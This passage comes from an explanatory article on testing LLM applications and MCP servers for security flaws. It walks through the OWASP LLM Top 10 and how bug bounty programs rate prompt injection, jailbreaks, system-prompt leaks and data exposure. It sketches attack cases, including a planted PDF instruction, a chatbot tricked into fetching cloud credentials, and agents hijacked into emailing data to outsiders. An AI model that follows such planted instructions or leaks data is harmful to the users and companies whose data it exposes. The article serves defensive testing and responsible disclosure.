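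The post's fourth suggestion is to give coding agents Semgrep's own MCP server so they can scan the code they write. This suggestion is also an advertisement for Semgrep. Scanning may catch bugs in the code, but it doesn't protect against a malicious server.

MCP has changed since she wrote. The November 2025 revision mainly improved authorization and added guidance on tool names. A larger revision, announced on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), tightened authorization again and removed sessions, so each request now stands alone. Servers may now request input from the user only while handling a client's request. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists no way to sign or pin tool descriptions. Clients can now store a tool list for a set time to reduce traffic, but the next list may still differ.

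Two of the July changes affect testers directly. A server that needs to keep state between calls can now issue an identifier, which the model passes back as an argument. The two-account test suits these identifiers, because the server should reject account A's identifier when account B sends it. The revision also deprecates Roots, the feature clients used to specify which folders a server could use. Boberg's checklist includes checking paths against Roots, so that item is going out of date. Developers can instead set the folder in the server's configuration or pass it as a tool parameter. Configuration looks safer, because the model may supply the parameter that is supposed to restrict it.

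### The case against a ban

Paxton-Fear and Dennison call a ban on MCP and similar tools a mistake. They argue that the next generation of applications is being built on these tools, and that security teams can still influence the technology while it is new. They also warn that developers will see teams that always refuse as blockers. Their prediction about adoption has held up well. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, four times the figure at the start of the year. Koi adds that developers already adopt such tools without telling their security teams, so a ban might just hide the tools.

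But popularity doesn't make a tool safe. BeyondMachines, a security news site, responded to the postmark-mcp case by advising "If you are considering using an MCP server, don't", though it allows exceptions after a strict review. David C argues, more convincingly, that because nobody can remove the risk of prompt injection entirely, an organisation has to ask whether it could live with a successful attack. If it couldn't, the task may not suit an LLM. Using only approved servers doesn't settle this question, because the agent can still process a malicious email.

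His argument counts more against particular uses of agents than against MCP as a whole, and an approved list already bans every server that isn't on it. Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, content from untrusted sources and a way to send data out is useful for deciding which uses to refuse. An agent that reads a company's incoming mail, searches its customer records and can email anyone has all three. It would still be a useful assistant if it couldn't email outsiders, and a tester can check that restriction by asking it to email an outside address that she controls.

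## Which AI findings bug bounty programs accept

If the agent does email the tester's outside address, the company's bug bounty rules determine whether it pays her for reporting it. Those rules often borrow from the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, an undated guide for organisations, recommends the list as a starting point for deciding what testers may report. Bugcrowd also drew on the list when it first classified LLM flaws.

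### The OWASP list and its editions

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. Its LLM list began in spring 2023 with Steve Wilson, then at Contrast Security. As he recounts in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, he gave ChatGPT some examples from OWASP's list for web applications and asked it to draft a similar one for LLMs. He sent the result to Jeff Williams, who had written the first web list, without telling him that ChatGPT had written most of it, and Williams encouraged him.

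Nearly 500 experts then joined the project, wrote up 43 possible threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting, according to OWASP. Version 1.0 came out in August 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* reports that the 2025 edition added system prompt leakage and weaknesses in vector search. Insecure plugin design and model theft no longer have their own entries.

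The current edition, dated 4 August 2026, is the first to combine a vote of practitioners with records of real incidents. The vote counted for 75 percent and the incidents for 25 percent, according to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, and 6,639 incidents had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection ranks first because of the vote. On incidents alone, it wouldn't have made the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to block it, so few successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but practitioners may instead overrate the risk, and the incident data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top on incidents, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*.

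OWASP ranks risks but doesn't decide which findings a program will pay for, so the last column of this table is only a rule of thumb.

| 2026 rank (2025 rank) | Category | In plain words | Example | Does a report need further proof of harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1) | Prompt injection | Text changes the model's behaviour in a way the developer didn't intend | A hidden line in a PDF redirects an assistant | Yes: show the data or action it reached |
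| 2 (2) | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals private data | A public chatbot quotes a staff file | Usually not, if the data is real and private |
| 3 (6) | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its task needs | A document reader can also delete documents | Yes: show an unauthorised action |
| 4 (3) | Supply chain | An outside model, dataset or library is unsafe | A model file runs an attacker's code when it loads | Yes: show that the system in scope uses it |
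| 5 (4) | Data and model poisoning | An attacker corrupts the data or the model itself | A trigger phrase switches on hidden behaviour | Yes: show that an outsider can do it |
| 6 (10) | Unbounded consumption | A cheap request causes expensive computation | One message sets off dozens of model calls | Yes: measure the cost, within agreed limits |
| 7 (9) | Misinformation | The model produces a believable falsehood | A shop's bot invents a returns policy | Yes, and some programs exclude it anyway |
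| 8 (7, as system prompt leakage) | Hidden context exposure | Users obtain text meant only for the model | A chatbot prints its system prompt | Yes, unless the text contains a secret such as a password |
| 9 (8) | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The search system that picks documents for the model has a flaw | Result counts reveal another customer's files | Yes: show what leaks between two test accounts |
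| 10 (5) | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | A reply contains a script that a browser runs | Often: show that it affects someone besides the tester |

"LLM06" means excessive agency in OWASP's 2025 list and unbounded consumption in the 2026 one, and OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 entries in November 2026, according to DeepStrike's *OWASP LLM Top 10 Vulnerabilities*. A tester who cites a number should add the year. The severity examples in HackerOne's guide still include insecure plugin design, which comes from the 2023 list.

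Paxton-Fear doesn't seem to have published an opinion of the list. It has no entry for broken access control, which accounts for most of her own hacking, but several of its categories cover parts of the problem. If a bot shows a customer someone else's order, that is sensitive information disclosure, and if the account it uses to look up orders has too much access, that is excessive agency. HackerDNA, which sells security training, counts seven of the ten categories as familiar web problems in a new setting.

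### What a report needs besides a category

Every application that feeds outside text to a model is vulnerable to prompt injection to some degree, so a report of prompt injection alone gives the company little to act on. A valid report identifies an in-scope system and a security boundary the tester crossed, demonstrates harm, and includes steps that others can repeat.

Scope is harder to write for a model than for a website. HackerOne lets organisations list a model as its own type of asset, and advises them to name both the system, such as a chatbot, and the kind of testing they want, such as safety testing. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) argues that the scope also has to specify which model versions and tool settings count, because an attack that works on April's version of a model may fail on May's.

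The boundary should be one the company meant to enforce. HackerOne suggests stating the boundary explicitly, for example that the assistant must not access other users' data. A tester who gets a bot to reveal her own address hasn't crossed that boundary, though the finding can still receive a low rating under HackerOne's examples if the information is sensitive.

A penetration test described by Bugcrowd shows why demonstrating harm matters. A chatbot could fetch web pages, and nothing blocked it from internal addresses. The tester asked it to fetch the address where programs on a cloud server get their credentials. The bot displayed the response in the chat, and further requests produced temporary keys to the company's cloud account. Without the keys, the tester could have shown only that the chatbot followed an odd instruction. The keys also pointed to an ordinary fix, restricting the addresses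 the tool could contact.

In another test, instructions in an uploaded PDF led an assistant to reveal internal web addresses. Reviewers first treated this as a medium risk. The tester then used the addresses to explore the company's staging site, a private copy for trying out changes, and found weaker security there than on the live site. That made the leak look more serious, but a bounty hunter may not have permission to explore the staging site. If it isn't in scope, the hunter should report the addresses and ask before going further.

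Bugcrowd recommends recording the exact prompt or planted content, what the model did, the impact, and the test conditions, including the model version, the tools enabled and whether the system was live. HackerDNA says testers should plant instructions only in content they control, stop once they have proved the impact, and agree on a spending limit before testing for unbounded consumption, because those tests cost the target money.

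### Four findings under different rules

Bugcrowd's customers set their own scopes and rewards with help from its Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy, a shared classification of flaws. Bugcrowd (2023) added LLM flaws to the taxonomy on 19 December 2023. Dawson, a core member of the OWASP project, inspired the new entries, according to Bugcrowd's *Defining and Prioritizing AI Vulnerabilities for Security Testing*. Since March 2026, Bugcrowd has also used the taxonomy to suggest scores under CVSS, a standard severity system, for customers who opt in. A shared classification makes ratings more consistent, but testers can't tell from it whether a particular company wants their report.

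Jailbreaks rarely earn a payment in ordinary bug bounty programs. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, launched on 25 March 2026, covers risks that don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability, but even that program excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). A model that uses rude language or repeats information easily found with a search engine doesn't qualify. Google also doesn't pay for output that only breaks its content policy, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Microsoft may investigate such output, for instance if it contains weapons information that isn't readily available to the public, but its undated classification gives content problems no severity rating and lists no payments for any kind of flaw.

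The exceptions can pay well. The forum post describes a temporary OpenAI program that offered $25,000 for one jailbreak that worked on all five of its biological safety questions, and an Anthropic program that pays up to $35,000 for new jailbreak techniques. Both select their participants and require a non-disclosure agreement, so a beginner is unlikely to get in. For organisations that want safety reports from a wider group, HackerOne suggests paying a fixed sum per severity level, such as $250 for a prompt that produces an image containing blood.

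There is less agreement about leaked system prompts. Microsoft states that extracting one isn't a vulnerability. HackerOne's examples list a harmless leak as low severity, worth $500, and exposure of "hidden system prompts or sensitive request headers" as high, worth $5,000. The rating presumably depends on what the prompt contains. SecureFlag makes a similar distinction, based on whether the text reveals secrets or otherwise gives an attacker substantial help. Leaking the airline's system prompt harms nobody if it just tells the model to discuss only travel and keep its answers short, but the leak would be a serious finding if the prompt also contained a database password. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP tells developers to assume users can discover hidden context and to keep credentials out of it.

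Bug bounty programs mostly don't pay for hallucinations, the false statements that models generate. Google doesn't reward them, and HackerOne advises organisations to exclude harmless ones. This is a little awkward given how often misinformation appears in OWASP's incident data. But a bounty may be the wrong tool for it, since almost anyone can get a model to generate a false statement and the company can't fix each error separately. A report has a better chance of being accepted if the false statement causes an action that an ordinary check could prevent, such as a refund to a customer who isn't eligible.

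Exposing another user's data is the strongest of the four findings. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it can expose this data without any action by the victim, and as important if the victim has to click something. Google ranks leaks of sensitive data among its top priorities, according to the forum post, and its maximum AI reward is $20,000, for the most serious flaws in its most important products.

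HackerOne's sample payments are lower: $1,500 for sensitive information about another user, $5,000 for a broad leak and $7,000 if the assistant lets an attacker take over an account. Taken literally, these examples could mean that exposing a system prompt earns more than exposing a stranger's private data, which seems backwards. But they are only suggestions, and the same guide gives two other scales. The first sets minimum payments from $200 for a low-severity report to $5,000 for a critical one. The second, for systems that are complex to set up or have already been tested extensively, runs from $500 to $10,000.

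### Who should receive the report

A good report can still fail if it goes to a company that can't fix the problem. Thacker compares LLM applications to cloud computing, where the supplier secures the service and the customer secures whatever it builds on top. The model provider is responsible for the model's training and basic capabilities, while the application developer is responsible for the software around the model, including how it handles the model's output. Users are responsible for little beyond following their employer's rules on AI, though they can report flaws they find.

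If a tester gets the airline's chatbot to give a recipe for a nerve agent, that is mainly the model provider's problem, and she should check whether the provider has a safety program. If changing the conversation number reveals somebody else's chat, she should tell the airline, because the model provider has no control over the airline's API.

The division helps less with prompt injection, where both parties share responsibility and each could blame the other. A tester can get around this by reporting the part the recipient can change. The airline can't make the model immune to a planted instruction in a booking, but it can remove the tool that sent the passenger's details to an outsider. Thacker likewise advises testers to explain why the problem is the company's responsibility and to suggest a fix.

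OpenAI trains its models and also builds applications such as ChatGPT, so both kinds of report go to the same company but to different programs. The Safety Bug Bounty covers hijacked agents, and the Security Bug Bounty covers flaws that give users access beyond their permissions. OpenAI may move a report between the two, so choosing the wrong one shouldn't disqualify the report. Testing that involves MCP must also comply with the terms of any third party. A tester can plant a malicious tool description on her own server, but OpenAI's permission doesn't cover planting one on somebody else's.

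### Failures that happen only some of the time

OpenAI accepts reports of hijacked agents only if the attacker's text works at least 50 percent of the time. According to the forum post, this threshold is far too high because a rare failure can still do a lot of damage. An attacker can also repeat an attack easily. A planted instruction that works 5 percent of the time doesn't qualify, but an attacker who emails it to 1,000 people whose agents process their mail should succeed against about 50 of them.

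If each attempt is independent, a triage reviewer who tries the same attack ten times has a 60 percent chance of seeing nothing happen. She would need about 60 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it work at least once, and until it did, she couldn't distinguish the report from a mistaken or invented one. The program's rules, as quoted in the forum post, therefore make the researcher responsible for showing that a result isn't "a one-off fluke". Triage teams understandably want this, since AI-written reports are already overwhelming projects such as curl. OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement why the threshold is 50 percent rather than, say, 10.

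The objection is weaker in one respect than the post suggests, because the announcement applies the 50 percent threshold only to attacks in which outside text hijacks an agent, not to safety reports in general. The threshold doesn't apply to the post's example of a terrorist who needs just one successful jailbreak, since the program doesn't accept jailbreaks at all. The rules quoted in the post also allow "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the impact is high. It isn't clear how that fits with the threshold, so a researcher with a serious attack that works 20 percent of the time can't be sure how OpenAI would treat it.

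The post also reports that OpenAI's program had rewarded only six vulnerabilities, with an average payment of $250, the program's minimum, over the previous three months. It says the program began in July 2025, eight months before the public launch, so there may have been an earlier, quieter phase. These figures are little help in determining the threshold for acceptance because they don't include the number of reports OpenAI rejected or its reasons. The post's most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust.

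Uzonyi's report about ChatGPT is better evidence for the objection. OpenAI closed it as not reproducible, then later gave it the highest severity. A strict reproducibility test would have left the underlying fault in place. A 50 percent threshold is a poor way to decide which reports to investigate when the possible harm is serious, though it may be a reasonable way to decide which ones earn a routine payment.

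Researchers can help by giving counts, such as "7 successes in 40 attempts", with the date and model version. A few attempts aren't enough to show whether an attack's success rate is above or below the threshold. An attack that works 40 percent of the time will succeed at least five times in about 37 percent of ten-attempt trials. Updates can also change the success rate between the report and triage. HackerOne recommends freezing non-critical updates while a bounty is running, which is practical for an event of a few weeks but much less so for a program that never closes.

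Sometimes the tester can avoid the problem by finding an ordinary bug that causes the unreliable behavior. If a support bot reveals a stranger's order in one conversation out of 20, but the shop's API returns it every time, the triage team can confirm the flaw with one API request.
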